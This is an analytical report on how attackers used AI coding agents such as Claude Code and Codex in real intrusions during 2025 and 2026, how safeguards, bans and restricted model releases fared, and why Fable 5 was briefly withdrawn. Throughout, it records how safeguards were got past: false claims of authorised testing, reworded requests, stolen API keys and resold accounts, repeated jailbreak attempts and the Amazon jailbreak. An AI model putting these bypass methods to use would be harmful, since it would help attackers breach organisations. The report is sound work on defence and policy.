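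The security company Volexity had shown that it was possible to publish more when it reported, on 8 October 2025, on another group that it linked to China and believed to be using language models. Volexity published indicators and explained that it based this belief on the group's many varied, fast-moving campaigns and its nonsensical decisions. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

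Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, and that it hadn't wanted to release them to the general public. Anthropic also warned the organisations it knew were affected. Private sharing helps only those partners check their systems, and it leaves outside researchers unable to test Anthropic's account. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for some of its newer cases.

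Lee argued that the targets' security teams couldn't have seen the opening stages, because reconnaissance and exploit writing took place inside Anthropic's service. He is right about exploit writing, but Claude had to scan the targets' systems to map them, and a security team could have noticed the scans.

Anthropic's shorter summary expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but neither the summary nor the full report included evidence for this. Anthropic staff gave some later. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it also kept to Chinese lunch breaks. Klein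 said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

The working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake and match those of anyone in the same time zone. The choice of targets is also weak evidence, since many governments would like to read the files of large technology companies and foreign agencies. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the technical details that Anthropic withheld.

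China denied involvement. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he wasn't familiar with the report, criticised accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking. He offered no evidence of his own, though The Star's headline called his response a refutation.

Some specialists found it odd that the hackers used Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, pointed out that a Chinese state group could use private models at home, whereas an American company was likely to notice the attack. She suggested that the hackers wanted the US government to see what they could do. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why hackers from a country supposedly doing so well in AI needed Anthropic's model.

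A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. Graham thought the group had probably chosen it for its skill at programming and at working as an agent. APT28 had also accepted the risk of relying on a foreign service when it used an Alibaba model hosted by an American company. The group that used Claude went to great trouble to hide its accounts, so it did not seem to want attention.

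Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic had an interest in how the public understood the case, since its report recommended using AI for defence and described how its own investigators had used Claude. Meta also had an interest, because it competed with Anthropic and released open-weight models. These interests don't establish whether the attack took place as described.

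Official documents about the operation show that Anthropic's findings were taken seriously, but they don't independently confirm them. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that also lists LAMEHUG, has an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry attributes the operation to a group with a "likely" connection to China and repeats the details in Anthropic's report. Senators Hassan and Ernst, who wrote to the US national cyber director about the case, and the House committee relied on the same report.

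Other research makes it easier to believe that an agent could do much of what Anthropic described. CyberScoop reports that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. In December, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the House hearing about an experiment by Stanford researchers on a live network. Their agent did better than nine of ten professional testers, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were real.

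In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using GTG-1002's method. This supports the claim that the method was practical, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic. In the same report the company called the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than "high confidence", and it didn't explain the difference. The account of what Claude did is detailed and plausible, but the attribution depends much more on trusting the company.

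### Skill, autonomy and technique

GTG-1002 was the more skilled attacker. It had the money and expertise to build a framework, hide a network of accounts and run many intrusions at once, and it seems to have had other teams ready to take over. GTG-2002 appears to have been one person, whom Anthropic also described as sophisticated. GTG-2002's detailed instructions to Claude support that description, since a beginner wouldn't have known what to put in them.

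Anthropic concluded from the espionage campaign that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks. The argument is that the tools were free and others could copy the framework, so the next group would need less skill than the one that built it. This was a reasonable prediction in November 2025, but neither the espionage campaign nor the extortion operation demonstrates it, and Anthropic hadn't yet described any such attackers.

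A lesser-known case from August is better evidence about beginners. Anthropic found a criminal who sold ransomware on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have made its essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. The first advertisement dated from January 2025. The case is an exception to Hughes and colleagues' finding that beginners on the forums mostly gained little from chatbots. Anthropic gave no evidence of how well the ransomware worked for buyers.

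GTG-1002 is usually ranked as the more autonomous operation because Claude worked for hours between approvals and on many targets at once. But the criminal behind GTG-2002 let Claude choose which data to steal and how much money to demand, while GTG-1002's espionage operators made the final choice of what to take. A likely reason is that a clumsy theft could expose an intelligence operation, which is worse than losing one ransom payment through a badly judged demand.

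Neither attacker used a new kind of technique. GTG-2002 disguised a known tool and had Claude write a substitute. Graham told Congress that GTG-1002's campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods. Guru and colleagues later counted 30 techniques in that campaign. Dozens of medium-risk users had each tried about as many, and several low-risk users had tried more. A count of techniques would therefore have missed what was new about GTG-1002, which was a framework that linked them into a working operation. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 because of that framework.

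### From release to use

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol on 24 November 2024, released Claude Code as a preview on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. The November report dates the findings about GTG-2002 to June 2025. GTG-1002's first confirmed attack came less than two weeks before Anthropic noticed it in mid-September, so probably in the first half of that month.

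| Counting from | To GTG-2002 | To GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | No reported use | 9 to 10 months |
| Preview of Claude Code | 3 to 4 months | 6 to 7 months |
| General release of Claude Code | Less than 6 weeks | 3 to 4 months |
| Release of the Claude model | Unknown | Unknown |

The dates for GTG-2002 are uncertain. In August Anthropic wrote that the 17 victims had come "in just the last month". If that meant the month before publication, the activity took place about five to six months after the preview, but Anthropic may have written that part of the report earlier.

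These intervals are upper limits on how long attackers took to adopt Claude Code, since Anthropic may have missed earlier use. GTG-1002's interval also includes the time it took to build its framework, so a group that could copy a finished one might need much less. As with the earlier chatbots, the general release left defenders with essentially no time to prepare.

The intervals don't show how long attackers took to exploit a new level of skill in the models, because Claude Code can run different Claude models and Anthropic didn't disclose which ones the attackers had used. The true lag was longer than the table suggests if an older model would have been good enough, and shorter if the attackers needed a model that had only just come out. Anthropic wrote that the espionage campaign relied on abilities that had been absent or much less developed a year earlier: following complex instructions,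 working with little supervision and using other software. If so, the lag for this kind of attack was probably less than a year.

Klein's recollections also suggest rapid change. In March 2025 Anthropic saw attackers copying text to and from a chatbot as they tried to write malware or deceptive emails. After Claude Code came out, attackers used it to produce scripts faster. By September one group was using it to run most of an intrusion. These were different attackers, however, and the last group was the most advanced Anthropic had found.

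Of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code. Criminals had widely adopted the agent by March 2026, but using it for the later stages of an intrusion was still uncommon among the people Anthropic caught.

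## How attackers kept access to closed models, late 2025 to September 2026

An attacker can subscribe to a closed model on the day it goes on general sale, so defenders have time to prepare only if safeguards stop the model from helping, and only until the attacker finds a way to phrase requests that gets past them. Several attackers' records that became public in 2026 suggest that neither refusals nor bans delayed these attackers for long.

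### A low-skilled attacker and 14 companies

The fullest records come from a server that a hacker had broken into and was using to attack others with two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the hacker's files and passed them to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) draws on more than 1,000 sessions with the agents, including the hacker's prompts and the models' written reasoning. The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

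The hacker had stolen his copy of Claude Code. He seems to have broken into a web developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to his own machine two weeks later. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that his files included other stolen installations, so he probably stole them routinely.

Claude did most of the hacking. The attacker often gave it only vague orders, and it looked for exposed services, researched their known vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, and collected passwords and data. He used Codex for smaller jobs, such as checking reports and researching the market for stolen access, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*.

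The researchers concluded that Claude supplied much of the skill the man lacked. His vague orders alone don't prove this, since an expert might also leave routine work to an agent, but he made other beginner's mistakes, such as having Claude edit his CV, which gave his full name and helped the researchers place him in Addis Ababa. They found no evidence that he made money from the break-ins.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2-Codex flagged one, together fewer than one per 100 sessions. The rate for criminal requests may have been somewhat higher, because the session total may include the web developer's harmless sessions, which were also on the stolen installation. The count of violations also seems to leave out some ordinary refusals, because VPN Central reports that Codex declined several requests, such as scanning a live target without authorisation.

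The man told the agents that he was carrying out an authorised test. Companies do hire people to break into their networks and report how they did it, which is known as penetration testing or red teaming. These testers scan the same kinds of systems as criminals and use the same exploits. They have the client's permission, but a model can't check whether a user has it. Years earlier, OALABS Research had noticed in a ransomware gang's leaked manual that often the only difference between the crime and a legitimate test was who paid for the report. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the case shows that nobody can tell a criminal from a tester without more context, not necessarily that safeguards are ineffective.

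Most of the warnings came after the man had stolen the data, when he asked how to profit from it, something a tester would have little reason to do. He then reworded his requests and got a list of options that included extortion and selling access to other criminals.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so the man took at most about ten to twelve weeks to start using it for attacks. Safeguards probably caused little of the delay, because he got past them with a simple false claim.

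### Firewalls in 55 countries and Mexican government agencies

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attackers used at least two commercial AI services, which it doesn't name. They looked for firewalls with login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords, rather than exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. AI-written programs helped them do this on a large scale.

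The attackers then entered the networks behind some of the firewalls. At several organisations they copied the full database of login details. They also targeted backup systems, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack. AI gave them many more victims but didn't make them much more dangerous to well-protected organisations. Their own notes record repeated failures against systems with up-to-date software. Amazon found that they couldn't repair a broken exploit or improvise when an AI-written plan failed, so they moved on to easier targets.

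In Mexico, a hacker used Claude to break into government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The Israeli security company Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude while looking for publicly accessible traces of attacks, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The hacker had claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay people for reporting flaws in their systems.

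Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that Gambit first counted ten Mexican agencies and a financial institution among the victims. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) gives a later figure of nine agencies. The victims included the federal tax authority and the electoral institute. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker, though Gambit suggested a possible link to a foreign government. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.

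The hacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and, according to Gambit, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's models refused to help with the hacking but sorted documents, which looks like ordinary office work.

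In all three cases, outsiders found the evidence because the attackers left it where others could read it. Careful attackers don't do that, so these cases may make attackers in general look less competent than they are. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) studies a larger collection of prompt logs that hackers left behind by mistake. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels in the collection mostly used closed models and easily got past the safeguards. Closed models may be overrepresented because the logs came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which people normally use with closed models.

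### What the developers found on their own services

Developers have a better chance of catching careful attackers because they can see requests as they arrive. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, though the company usually doesn't specify the version. Anthropic says its own threat intelligence team found the operations but reveals little about how it detected each one.

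| Attacker | Main uses of Claude | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies | Phishing, building malware, sorting stolen data | Targeted more than 20 organisations; took email from at least eight |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | Searching for zero-days, reconnaissance | Targeted about 50 organisations; took personal data from an education company and a government agency |
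| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding exposed login details, stealing data | Took over a terabyte from one company and the data of about 200 customers of another |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Attacking hotel-booking and finance companies, then AI companies | Sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
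| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist, spring 2026 | Writing exploits, building a search engine for stolen personal data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, including European political organisations |

AI made some of these operations very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Security software recognises much malware by features it shares with known samples, so attackers used to have to spend time changing a tool once defenders had identified it. The Russian spy group GTG-20006 automated this work by having AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild it until they no longer did. A new detection therefore delayed the group very little, though Anthropic claims only that "in theory" attackers could now adapt faster than defenders.

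GTG-10007 had agents look for flaws around the clock. One search of network devices found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product. Hughes and colleagues' study of public crime forums was likely to miss skilled groups like this one.

Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian espionage group, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist is a better example, because one person ran a campaign that would once have needed a team, though Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could have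 done without Claude. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it says people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes the criminals' zero-day exploit, which Google believes an AI model helped to find and write. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular program for managing computer systems, though the attackers still needed a valid password. The flaw came from an exception a programmer had written into the login rules. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and can miss such errors, but a language model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the code.

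The criminals planned to attack many organisations at once. Google alerted the program's makers and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably hampered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google also found state hackers working on a larger scale than before. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security company.

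In another Google case, a malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returned the taps and swipes to make. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, but PROMPTSPY's makers had prepared for this by building in a way to give infected phones new access to Gemini remotely.

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports have focused on other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation. Its cases included romance scams and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is about propaganda.

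OpenAI published several hacking cases in October 2025, including that of Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop malware. *Phishing and scripting support* (OpenAI, 2025) describes banning accounts that overlapped with the Chinese-linked group that Volexity had suspected of using language models. An email address behind at least one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI and Volexity had separate evidence about the same attackers, which is unusual.

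In 2025, OpenAI believed that attackers were using its models to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Google's zero-day case made that harder to believe about AI models in general.

### Stolen and resold access

Many of these attackers used other people's accounts, so a ban did them less harm than it would an attacker with only one account. Software usually connects to an AI service with an API key, a kind of password that identifies the customer to charge. Companies sometimes leave keys in published code, phone apps or websites, where criminals look for them. A stolen key gives an attacker free use of the model, and the AI developer's records show the requests as coming from the key's owner.

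The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic also found that ShinyHunters affiliates had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Neither the keys' owners nor Anthropic cut off these attackers quickly.

Criminals who steal keys and logins often sell them through brokers to resellers, who replace each one when it stops working. Other resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that such resellers have automated the sign-ups and exploit free trials.

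Anthropic says some of the biggest users of these networks are Chinese AI companies that collect Claude's answers to train their own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Few criminals have Alibaba's money, but a reseller can spread the cost of replacing accounts over many customers.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. Buyers of criminal chatbots in 2023 had similar trouble telling which model they were getting, or whether they would get one at all.

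GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. If one had worked, a criminal would have had the model before most defenders did.

### Filters, bans and identity checks

Developers screen requests with classifiers, programs trained to recognise signs of misuse. Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, has stricter safeguards against hacking than the company's older models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or with Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the public. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Fable was on sale for only part of the period, attackers who got what they needed from Opus had little reason to switch, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

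Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, provides better evidence. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Engadget reports that, after the Mexican breach, an Anthropic spokesperson had said Opus 4.6 had tools to disrupt such misuse. Strict safeguards on one model may therefore delay attackers only until they find a less protected model that is good enough.

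Persistence can also defeat safeguards. One AI company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. If safeguards block each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

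$$1-p^n.$$

If safeguards block 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 12,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice. A hacker might lose an account before the hundredth attempt but could continue with a supply of stolen keys.

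A single request is weak evidence of intent, so developers also judge users by their wider behaviour. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* describes the company's risk score, which combines evidence about who the user is, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The score draws on the user's activity across Anthropic's services, which could expose someone who claims to be a tester in one conversation and asks about ransoms in another. It may work less well on stolen accounts, where the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's, as in the OALABS case.

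Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country where it isn't available. It bans accounts that fail the check. Criminals already know how to beat such checks on other services. GTG-50020, for example, had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces.

Under trusted access programmes, developers vet defenders, then give them help that other users can't get. Vetting provides some context that a request lacks, such as whom the user works for. It also makes approved users and their accounts more attractive targets. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through these programmes.

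All these measures can get in the way of honest users, but there are few public figures on how often this happens. OALABS Research ran into this problem when it used Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs, which covered more than 1,000 sessions of mostly successful crime. Claude flagged the researchers' work several times.

Even an accurate filter would block many honest users, because most people who ask for help with security are honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are criminals, and a filter blocks 90% of the criminals and only 1% of everyone else. It would block 90 criminals and 999 honest users, or about 11 honest users for every criminal.

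The OALABS researchers therefore oppose broader refusals, which they think would hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker could switch to an older model or to an open-weight one such as Kimi. Uren agrees, arguing that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. The strength of this argument depends on how much an attacker would lose by switching. The man in Addis Ababa was using Opus 4.5 in February 2026, although Moonshot had released the open-weight Kimi 2.5 in late January, so he may have thought Claude was better. But Claude's safeguards hindered him so little that we can't tell from his choice what he would have done if they had been stricter.

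## Restricted release of the strongest models, April to July 2026

Filters and bans did little to keep attackers off models on general sale. Anthropic tried a stricter measure with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It withheld the model from the public and let only selected organisations use it, and only to make software safer. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale the same month. The two models did about equally well on some tests, so it isn't clear how much capability Anthropic's restriction kept from attackers.

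### How good the April models were

AISI gives models two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, which mostly tests one skill at a time. In a cyber range, it must carry out a long attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges 73% of the time. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

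Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times in ten, as often as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

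AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Both April models beat both trends, but AISI couldn't measure by how much because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

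The ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are present, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside. But many real victims have networks like that. The criminals who broke into FortiGate firewalls early in 2026 gave up on well-protected organisations and looked for easier ones.

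Some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. If older models could do much the same, withholding Mythos would have delayed attackers very little and given defenders little extra time to prepare.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), which combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Epoch AI found that some people who thought the two models were equal had seen results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others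 had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. The organisations that used it found far more than before, but they spent far more on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, was a hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already examined it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

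Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws probably because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This makes restricting the model look more sensible. Defenders can often fix a flaw without a working exploit, so generally available models could already do much of what they needed. Mythos Preview had improved most at writing exploits, which attackers do need.

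### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. About 50 partners got access at first, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Their job was to find and fix flaws in software that much of the world depends on before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

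By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of them. On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Mozilla announced that it had found and fixed 271 flaws of all grades in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

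Anthropic did publish such figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
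| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking first, at the maintainers' request. If the remaining estimates were as accurate as the checked ones, the projects contained nearly 3,900 real, severe flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

Anthropic expected the number of fixes to rise soon. By convention, a software maker has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of the reports were recent. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers did not announce. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Even if all 75 fixes came in the 45 days after the launch, fixing 3,900 flaws at that rate would take more than six years.

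Companies that fixed their own code worked much faster. They used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new Anthropic service. Repair speed seems to have depended more on whether the code's owner employed engineers than on which model found the flaw.

Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It's unclear how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the extra spending. Publishing a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix, which Anthropic warned often takes a long time.

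The large software companies therefore made good use of the first weeks, while open-source projects had barely started their repairs. Most other organisations couldn't use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The project protects more people than the number of partners suggests, because a fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. However, such a fix does little for a hospital that runs outdated software or has weak passwords.

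### Unauthorised access from the first day

A few people outside the project apparently got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private chat group had been using it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about from an earlier data theft at another company.

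The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. This is strong evidence of access, although Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The group was interested in unreleased models, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos Preview for attacks.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He took the case as proof that China had the model too. The case shows that a determined group could get past the restriction with almost no hacking skill, but not that China had done so. It also makes Anthropic's later finding of no malicious hacking with Mythos less reassuring, because the company apparently didn't notice the chat group for two weeks.

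### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that passed requests about hacking and some other subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for the public release of a model this capable, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It now considered its safeguards strong enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

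At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a security threat.

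Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter containing the order that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reports. The jailbreak seems to have prompted the order, but the evidence for this comes from Anthropic and the press rather than from the letter.

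Anthropic first described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, and said the method had found a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), a longer account, adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

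Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

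The tests suggest that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't rule out a worse one, and AISI's progress gave officials some reason to worry. Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak could unlock some of those harmless requests without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities, and Anthropic thought Amazon's had done only that.

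Politics may also have played a part. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An export control expert said the department had never before used the power it relied on in June, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the rules covered a model that people use remotely. But Anthropic wasn't the only company affected. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in June at the government's request.

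Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He reserved the right to bring the controls back.

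Anthropic and several partners also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what someone can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. On 12 June, officials and the company had no agreed way to settle that question.

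### Whether the delay was worth having

The case for restricting a model is that defenders can use it to fix flaws before attackers can use it to find them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". Helen Toner made a broader case in 2025 for an "adaptation buffer". She compared the falling cost of dangerous AI skills to a hypothetical fall in the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb, which would eventually force inspectors to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

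Toner therefore wanted governments and companies to use the delay to prepare. They could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build the newest models into defensive products, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Most of this work doesn't require access to a restricted model, and much of it takes longer than patching a browser.

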